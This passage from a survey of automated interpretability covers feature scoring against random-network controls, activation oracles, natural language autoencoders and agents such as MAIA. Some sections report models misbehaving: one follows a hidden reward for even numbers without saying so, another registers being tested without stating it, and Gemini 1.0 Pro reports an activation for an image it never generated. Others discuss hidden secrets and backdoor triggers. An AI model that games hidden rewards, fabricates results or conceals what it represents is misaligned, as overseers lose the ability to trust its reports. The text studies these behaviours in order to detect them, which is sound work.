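Many researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, and from simulation to scores that take less compute. Paulo and colleagues introduced two such scores, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a feature's description and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers can summarise the results of either test as an AUC.

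Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what the scores would be for a network that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published weights. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the trained and random networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had the language model Llama 3.1 describe and score them.

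For the largest network, with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of very small networks also found a clear difference. The problem therefore gets worse with size, and the networks people most want to understand are much larger than these.

A random network probably has describable features because it still represents each word consistently. The list of numbers for "Tuesday" is random but the same every time the word appears, and the random layers that follow leave a recognisable trace of it. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that trace, and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word Tuesday". Heap and colleagues tested a version of the trained network in which every occurrence of a word got new random numbers, and the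 scores for its feature descriptions dropped to near chance.

The descriptions of the random networks' features are often correct, but they describe patterns in the text, not anything the networks learned. They score about as well as descriptions of a trained network's features, so a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many tokens activate a feature. They measured it with entropy:

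$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is only a rough guide, though. It was consistently high in the version with new random numbers for every word, whose features could hardly be described at all.

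### Recommended controls

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised copy of the network, and measuring how abstract the features are. Following Huang and colleagues, researchers should also test a description on two kinds of input. Examples generated from the description reveal whether it is too broad, and inputs that activate the unit reveal whether it is too narrow. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers also need to change the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. The effect should be larger than that of changing randomly chosen units and at least as large as that of changing units chosen by simple correlation.

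Another control is to try the method on units whose correct description is already known. Atkinson and Feucht report on a study in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues built artificial units that respond to a chosen property of a text, such as sarcasm. The method that Singh, Hsu and colleagues tested recovered the right description for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when they added noise or restricted the text it could use. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the text came from the same dataset as the properties. This kind of test also can't show what the method does with a feature that has no name, because it only uses units whose properties people can already name.

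### Translating a state into a list of words

All these methods summarise a unit's behaviour over many inputs, but someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular strange answer needs to know what its activations represented at the time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that turns a single state into a ranked list of words.

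The lens lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activations **h** in layer ℓ would alter the activations in the final layer. They average the result over many positions in a thousand prompts, which leaves one matrix for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t)$$

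To read a state, the method multiplies it by *J*ℓ and then applies the model's last step, which converts final-layer activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form the list. Averaging over prompts removes connections that exist only in one context.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Huang and colleagues looked for this sort of causal evidence in single neurons and did not find it.

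The lens covers only a small part of what the model represents. The word directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model can use information that never appears in the list. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed-width lines and broke its own lines in about the right places. The lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions that correspond to numbers did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Some of the lists also make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether these lists are noise or something they fail to recognise.

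### Answering questions about a state

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in sentences. Unlike a list of words, a sentence shows how the words relate to each other. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle in *Activation Oracles* by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study.

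The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation. At each placeholder, the researchers add the recorded activations **v** to the oracle's own activations **h** in an early layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The fraction rescales **v** to the same length as **h**, so that activations from different layers and sources arrive at a similar strength.

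Nobody knows the full content of an activation, so the oracle is trained on questions whose answers are in the original text. In some of the roughly one million examples, the recorded model was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about that behaviour. In others, the oracle had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to predict the words just before or after the recorded ones.

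An oracle trained this way might merely reconstruct the text and answer from that, so Karvonen and colleagues tested it on information that the text did not contain. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had received a hidden instruction in coded form. The oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

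A third test used facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. The researchers trained models on these facts and recorded the models' activations for a prompt that gave only a person's name. For three openly available models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35% correctly. The oracles can therefore recover some facts that aren't in the prompt, but they miss most of the facts the models learned. Some of those facts may not be present in the activations at that point.

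Oracles make many mistakes, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty, so a wild guess looks the same as a well-founded answer. Simpler methods can also uncover a model's secret, such as having the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is". The researchers compared the oracle with such methods, and it did at least as well as the best of them on only two of three tasks.

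The question put to an oracle can influence its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to about ten percentage points. They also point out that an oracle asked whether a model represented the user as Russian can give a plausible answer without using the activations.

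### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method at Anthropic that needs no questions. A natural language autoencoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that a few short paragraphs of text take the place of the list of features. One language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations **h** and writes a description *z*. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training makes the following error as small as possible:

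$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output for the description *z*. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step alone, the reconstructor explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%.

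Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by altering them before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mainly on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording or order. The descriptions also generally agreed with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations.

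Editing a description can change what the model does. Asked to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended its line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, throughout the description and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's real activations. About half the time, the model's new line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

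Another experiment is more convincing, because inserting the word "mouse" might simply make a model more likely to write "mouse". The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the description, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty but not asking for an odd number. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

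The method has also helped to find faulty training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

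Many statements in the descriptions are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and statements repeated in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single statement was true. Further training improved the reconstruction without reducing the rate of false statements, so a better reconstruction score does not mean that a description is more truthful.

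These error rates come from statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The most interesting statements are about what the model represents but does not write, for example that it is being tested, and these can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this example indirectly, by varying how obvious it was that a situation was a test and checking whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

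The researchers examined 50 tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about being tested, but it doesn't establish how strongly the model represents it, since the rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers examine.

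### Features without names

All the methods in this section describe features in existing words, so they tend to give a nameless feature the name of something similar. Suppose a layer represents a nameless property as the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the closest word has the direction (1, 0). The property's overlap with the word is 0.8, so the word will appear high on a list such as the one the Jacobian lens produces. The output does not show the remaining 0.6, which lies at right angles to the word, so the reader cannot tell that the word fits only partly.

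If another word has the direction (0, 1), both words will appear, and the reader has to realise that together they stand for one property. This already happens with properties that have names, because the lens can only list single tokens. A state that represents a prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in a text) produces the separate words "prompt" and "injection". People who know the term can put the two words together, but they would have no reason to do so for a property that nobody has described before.

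Methods that write whole sentences can do better, because a long description can pick out something that no single word does. They are still biased towards familiar concepts. Explanation scores tend to be higher for features that are easy to put into English, because a simulator can only score a description it can interpret. Oracles are trained on questions that people thought to ask. The verbaliser of a natural language autoencoder is first trained to imitate Claude's summaries of what a language model might be attending to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces biases they have not studied. They also say that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

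It is hard to say how common such features are. The online discussion *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language* offers only an anecdote, in which one participant recalls looking through GPT-2's sparse autoencoder features and finding many that were coherent but had no exact word in any language the participant spoke. Natural language autoencoders fail to reconstruct 20 to 40% of variance, but that share also includes noise and the shortcomings of the two models, so it can't be used to measure nameless features.

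One option is to give the feature a new word before looking for a description. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about work with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, takes this approach. The researchers train a new word's embedding on examples of a concept and have the model describe the word in English. They then replace the word with the description in prompts to see whether the model behaves the same way. If the description works less well than the word, the difference indicates how much of the concept the description fails to convey.

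## Agents that run experiments on a network

A description of a neuron based on a fixed set of examples can fit all of them and still be wrong. If every photograph that activates a neuron shows a man in a suit, the neuron might respond to ties, collars or chins, and more photographs of men in suits won't show which. A picture of a tie on a hanger would help, because a neuron for ties should respond to it and a neuron for chins should not.

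An interpretability agent is an AI system that designs such tests itself. It proposes hypotheses about another network, chooses new inputs that could prove them wrong, runs the network on those inputs and uses the results to revise the hypotheses. Huang and colleagues also wrote new sentences to test descriptions, but they did so to grade finished descriptions rather than to improve them.

### Functions with known answers

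*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated interpretability agent and a benchmark to grade it. Nobody knows the correct description of most neurons in a real network, so the benchmark consists of more than 2,000 functions that the researchers defined themselves. Some calculate with numbers, some rearrange the letters of a word, and some look up facts. Many have deliberate irregularities. For example, one function returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for every country in South America.

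Another 200 functions imitate neurons that respond to one or two concepts. Behind each is a language model called Vicuna, with instructions to answer 1 if a word is associated with the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The agent, which was GPT-4 in the best version, sees none of this. It can only submit words and read the outputs. These are some of its results for a function whose concept was road transport:

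| Round | Words and outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | cat 0.0006, house 0.0007, car 0.9777 |
| 2 | love 0.0005, airplane 0.0014, bicycle 0.4149 |
| 3 | boat 0.0004, train 0.1294, bus 0.9763 |
| 4 | helicopter 0.0011, scooter 0.5351, motorcycle 0.9519 |

After the first round, the function could still have been responding to all vehicles or to all machines. The low outputs for "airplane" and "boat" ruled out both. The agent concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is nearly right but too broad, because the output for "train" was only 0.13.

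The agent made a worse mistake with a numeric function whose output drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input rises from about 3 to 9. It tested every whole number from −50 to 50, so it had all the data it needed, but it placed the drop between −6 and 0.

Schwettmann and colleagues graded verbal descriptions by having another language model use each one to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They compared the agent against GPT-4, which worked from ten ready-made examples, two of them related to the function, and against an agent that started with those examples and then ran experiments.

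| GPT-4's success rate | Experiments only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The agent usually began with simple words such as "apple" and "dog". For a concept as narrow as arachnids, it might never try a word that produced a high output. Experiments therefore added nothing for concepts once the agent had good examples. They helped with factual relations, perhaps because some relations had exceptions that ten examples could miss. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

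### MAIA's tools and procedure

Many of the same researchers then built MAIA, an agent for image networks, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). In MAIA, the vision-language model GPT-4V, which takes images and text and answers in text, operates a set of tools by writing short Python programs.

One of MAIA's tools finds the 15 images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that activate a neuron most strongly, and highlights the regions responsible. Another generates new images from text prompts, and a third edits images according to written instructions. MAIA can measure the neuron's activation on any of these images. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe an image or summarise what several images have in common. The copy isn't given MAIA's current hypotheses, so they can't influence its answer.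 MAIA records results in a log, because only logged results are available to it in later rounds.

In each round, MAIA lists several hypotheses, writes a program to test them, looks at the images and activations, and updates the list. It is instructed to consider both broad and narrow hypotheses and to allow for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Once it is confident, it stops and writes a description and a short label.

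MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the images that activated the neuron most, which showed people in formal dress and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed three explanations: facial expressions, chins and neckties. All three fitted the photographs, so MAIA generated and edited images to test each one separately. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. Only the necktie explanation predicts this. MAIA can also check whether context matters by generating the same object in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child.

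### MAIA compared with experts and single-pass labelling

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image networks. They compared it with MILAN, an earlier model that labels a neuron in a single pass from the images that activate it most. Eight interpretability researchers also described a quarter of the neurons, using the same tools as MAIA.

To test the descriptions, a language model wrote prompts for pictures that should activate each neuron and for unrelated ones. The prompts from all the methods went into one pool. Another language model chose the prompts that fitted each description best and worst, and an image generator turned them into pictures. Pooling the prompts helped to expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, a prompt about dogs may be chosen as unrelated, and the resulting picture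 may then activate the neuron strongly.

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three networks. In ResNet-152, for example, pictures that fitted MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN's and 4.15 for the experts'. CLIP-Dissect, another labelling method that runs no experiments, had a slightly larger difference in activation between fitting and unrelated pictures than MAIA in two of the networks: 2.23 compared with 2.17 in ResNet-152, and 1.81 compared with 1.66 in the image network CLIP. MAIA had a clear advantage only in the third network, DINO, where fitting pictures produced an average activation of 1.93, compared with 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect.

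The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were useful to people. Participants read a description and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron strongly, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Correct choices | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

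Rott Shaham and colleagues call MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of experts. This table suggests that they were somewhat worse, especially for DINO.

MAIA did better on 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known. Each was an object detector that detected whatever a text prompt named, such as stripes, "trains or instruments", or a dog only if there was also a leash. Human judges chose which of two descriptions better matched the correct one. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53%.

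### Misleading backgrounds and biased classes

MAIA can also help repair a network. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. When they changed which breed went with which background in the test pictures, the classifier was right 73.1% of the time.

The researchers picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and had MAIA run experiments on each. MAIA labelled 22 of them as responding to a single breed regardless of the background. The researchers then retrained the final step of the classifier using only those 22 neurons, still on pictures with the misleading backgrounds.

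| Neurons used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V's single-pass labels | 69.0% |
| 23 chosen from MILAN's labels | 78.6% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

This result is better evidence that experiments help than the description scores are, because GPT-4V did much worse when it only labelled the top images. A neuron's top images may all show a labrador on snow, and only a new picture can show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the snow. The evidence still comes from a single dataset, built with an obvious flaw that the researchers knew about.

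In a more exploratory study, MAIA searched for kinds of images within a class that ResNet-152 handles badly. It found that the network was likely to misclassify black labradors in the "labrador retriever" class, but it found no such weakness for "flagpole". Nobody measured how often such findings are correct.

### Confirmation bias and other failures

MAIA sometimes settles on a hypothesis too early. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the ImageNet photographs had. It then stopped experimenting and gave a label that fitted only that picture, without checking whether the neuron was responding to something more general. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and they also found that MAIA draws conclusions from very few images. Having a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the images reduces confirmation bias but does not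 eliminate it. MAIA's instructions may contribute to the bias, since they call for updating hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments, even though a low activation where the hypothesis predicts a high one is evidence against it.

Other errors come from the tools. The image editor sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture, and the generator may draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. MAIA can then mistake a failed edit for a fact about the neuron. Weaker vision-language models made poor agents because they made up results. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for example, reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture it had never generated.

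Later work has kept much of the design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reuse variables from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds.

### An agent that searches for features

MAIA needs someone to choose the neuron it studies. In a language model with thousands of features per layer, finding the right one may be harder than describing it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes a system that does both. A supervising agent passes requests to two others, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer.

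FeatureFinder starts with groups of prompts, such as texts in Spanish and texts in other languages. It records the activation of every feature on every prompt and looks for features that are more active in one group than in the others. A statistical test removes differences that could be due to chance. FeatureFinder also requires the difference to be large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, which it measures with Cohen's *d*:

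$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{group}} - \bar a_{\text{others}}}{s}$$

*d* is the difference in a feature's average activation between the two groups of prompts, divided by *s*, the typical spread within the groups. If a feature averages 5 on Spanish prompts and 2 on the others, with a spread of 2, then *d* is 1.5. A feature needs a *d* above 0.3 to pass.

This search produced 8,353 candidates for five families of languages. A language model then screened them for relevance and kept 69. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried the search on the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. It recovered two of four neurons that other researchers had found by hand, in less than two minutes instead of about a day. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, but the prompts were grouped by type of mark, so the neuron did not distinguish the groups.

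FeatureExplainer takes a feature and a first guess at its meaning. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs the model on them, and revises the guess. It ranks the competing descriptions on seven measures, including versions of the detection and fuzzing scores of Paulo and colleagues. If two different descriptions score about equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic. With GPT-4o mini, this costs 0.6 cents per feature, roughly 30 times as much as a single-pass description.

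For example, the single-pass description of one feature was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The feature actually responded to informal French, and every revised description mentioned this.

The overall results are harder to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised description ranked above the single-pass one.

| Model running the agent | Features | A revised description ranked first |
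|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

The comparison ranked the single-pass description against four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The rates for Gemini and Claude are close to 80% and the rate for GPT-4o mini is well below it, so these results don't show that revision improves a typical description.

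### What a feature responds to and what it does

Other agents concentrate on explaining features. *SAGE* (2025) divides this work among three language models. One proposes explanations, another writes texts to test them, and the third decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that examines what a feature does to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" but, when strengthened, make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature would leave out its effect on the output. Among features for which DAFI could reliably describe both the activating input and the effect on output, the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7%.

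For the input side, Liu and colleagues combine two measurements. *A* is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and *B* is the share of near misses that do not:

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

An overly broad description might have *A* = 0.6 and *B* = 0.9, which gives a combined score of 0.72. On 100 features, DAFI scored 91.4% and the SAGE agent 78.3%. But DAFI has an advantage in this comparison because it keeps revising its descriptions until they do well on these measurements, while SAGE was built around different ones.

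Liu and colleagues tested Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with no limit on its use. On a smaller set of 25 features, it scored 94.0% on the input side, slightly better than DAFI. It did worse than DAFI on the output side (54.8% compared with 66.7%) and used about 17 times as much text per feature.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the feature in a language model that best matches a given concept, such as Portuguese text. Ten agents built on recent models searched among 131,072 features in Gemma 2. They could write their own test texts and see which features responded. The researchers then compared each agent's choice with a feature that experts had selected.

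| | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds to the concept, relative to other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How far strengthening it turns the output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

No agent was best on all three measures. The agents were almost as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to Portuguese but not to English texts about Portuguese. They were much worse at finding one that makes the model write Portuguese. Part of this gap may be because some of the expert features came from a public list of features already used to steer the model. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often designed good tests but then misread the measurements, as GPT-4 did with the numeric function in 2023.

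### Whether the experiments make the difference

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of MAIA's creators, compared an agent with a single-pass method that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. Both had to explain the roles of components in six circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Human researchers had already published explanations of all six circuits.

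The agent chose its own experiments and made an average of 14 tool calls per component. The single-pass method received a fixed set of experimental results. Both often matched the published explanations, and the agent was not consistently better.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Claude had memorised the best-known circuit and could list its components and their roles without running anything. To check whether it still used the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on that circuit fell substantially once more than about 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the performance. The published explanations may also be wrong. One paper described a head as attending to the previous word or word piece, but in a sample of 150 texts the head attended mainly to that position only 42% of the time.

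Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change. The researchers calculate it once after exchanging the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to (KQ), and once after exchanging those that determine what it passes on (OV). A good grouping puts heads that are close by this measure in the same group. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping for the best-known circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The test can show that an agent has grouped the right heads, but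 not that it has described their role correctly.

### Patterns an agent cannot put into words

MAIA has to write a prompt for every image it generates or edits. It can detect a nameless pattern in photographs that activate a neuron, but it can't write a prompt for an image containing only that pattern. The artificial neurons used to test MAIA detect only things with names, so they don't test this weakness. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that these neurons don't cover simple edges, for example, or the wheel-and-spoke shape that flowers share with bicycle tyres.

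FeatureFinder has a similar limitation. It can find unnamed features, but only those that separate groups people have already labelled.

Other steps do not depend on words. Any agent can rank photographs by a neuron's activation. DAFI can insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template and check which ones activate a feature, without a hypothesis. When it started from such a sweep, its final input score was 88.5%, only about three points lower than when it started from ready-made examples. In FIND, an agent could describe a numeric function with a program. The image generator in the mugshot study altered faces without a description of the change. An agent could use a similar generator to make pairs of images that differ mainly in the unnamed pattern.

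Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model under study teach people its concepts through conversation, adapting to what each person already understands. They accept that this approach is somewhat less complete and less suitable for a model that might be deceptive. It also still relies mostly on words.

A more direct test would have an agent study images together with a neuron's activations, then rank new images by how strongly they should activate the neuron. If the agent ranked them well but a second model, given only the agent's written description, ranked them badly, the agent would have learned a pattern that it failed to put into words, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without names for the concepts. FIND and MAIA's evaluations grade only the final description or program,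 so they would count this agent as a failure.

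## Reading a network's weights without running it

An agent that experiments with inputs can only try some of them. If one rare phrase makes a language model misbehave, a thousand well-chosen texts may not include it. But a network's weights and architecture (the arrangement of its units) fully determine what it does with every possible input, which is the starting point of *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024). Earlier researchers had therefore trained models to predict facts about a network from its weights, mostly its training settings and accuracy.

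On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model could do more than this without special training. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asking what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They call all three tasks weight-space programming. The networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

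### What Astra could use in each experiment

The post describes eight experiments, and Astra's access varied between them. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists their results.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading** | | |
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Weights only | 3 of 3 |
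| Find the training language and the "copying heads" of three small language models | Weights and Python | All correct |
| Pick the language model trained to agree with users | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts |
| The same task | Also attention patterns on prompts Astra wrote | 3 of 3 pairs |
| **Repairing** | | |
| Fix a driving network that gets stuck on a ramp | A single reply, no trial runs | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
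| Improve a small language model at maths | Python and a budget of runs | From 7.9% to 48.1% |
| **Writing** | | |
| Write networks for three arcade games | Rules and source code, a single reply | 517 points in Breakout |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of practice games | Beat an equal-sized trained network |

The software developer Matthew Honnibal objected to the post's description of this as "natively" reading weights. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), he pointed out that only three experiments relied on raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the maths repair also involved running the model.

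The model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit, and Astra removed a direction in its activations that was causing the loop. This repair did not teach the model any maths. Kundu had Claude Opus 5.5 repair the same model, and the model's score rose from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. When Kundu tried this on another model, which rarely got stuck in loops, no edit helped.

### Naming a game from its weights

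Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, spent three days repeating and extending the MIT experiments. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway three times each, and both models named the right game all 12 times. On the three image generators, Astra was right 9 times out of 9 and Opus 5.5 was right 8 of 9.

The researchers then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps every number but destroys the arrangement. Both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using the arrangement to identify the games. The same control showed that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was guessing. It named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it did about as well on shuffled weights (4 of 14). For shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

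There is a simple reason why the arrangement gives the game away. Each network receives the board as several 10 × 10 grids of zeros and ones, called channels. One channel marks the agent's position, and others mark moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. The prompt said what each channel meant. From each cell *i* of each channel, 32 weights lead to the 32 neurons of the first layer. Their overall size is

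$$m_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{ij}^2}$$

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from cell *i* to neuron *j*. If all 32 weights are 0.05, *m*ᵢ is 0.28, and if they are all 0.5, it is 2.8. Colouring each cell by its *m*ᵢ gives a picture of the board.

The picture comes from the way training changes weights. Each change is proportional to the input:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto x_i\,\delta_j$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the value of the cell and δⱼ measures how neuron *j* affected the error. If nothing ever appears in a cell, *x*ᵢ is always zero and the cell's weights keep their small starting values. Breakout's paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the weights in the agent channel grow there and almost nowhere else. In Pong the agent channel shows a column, in Pac-Man the corridors of a maze, and in Freeway a vertical band in the middle.

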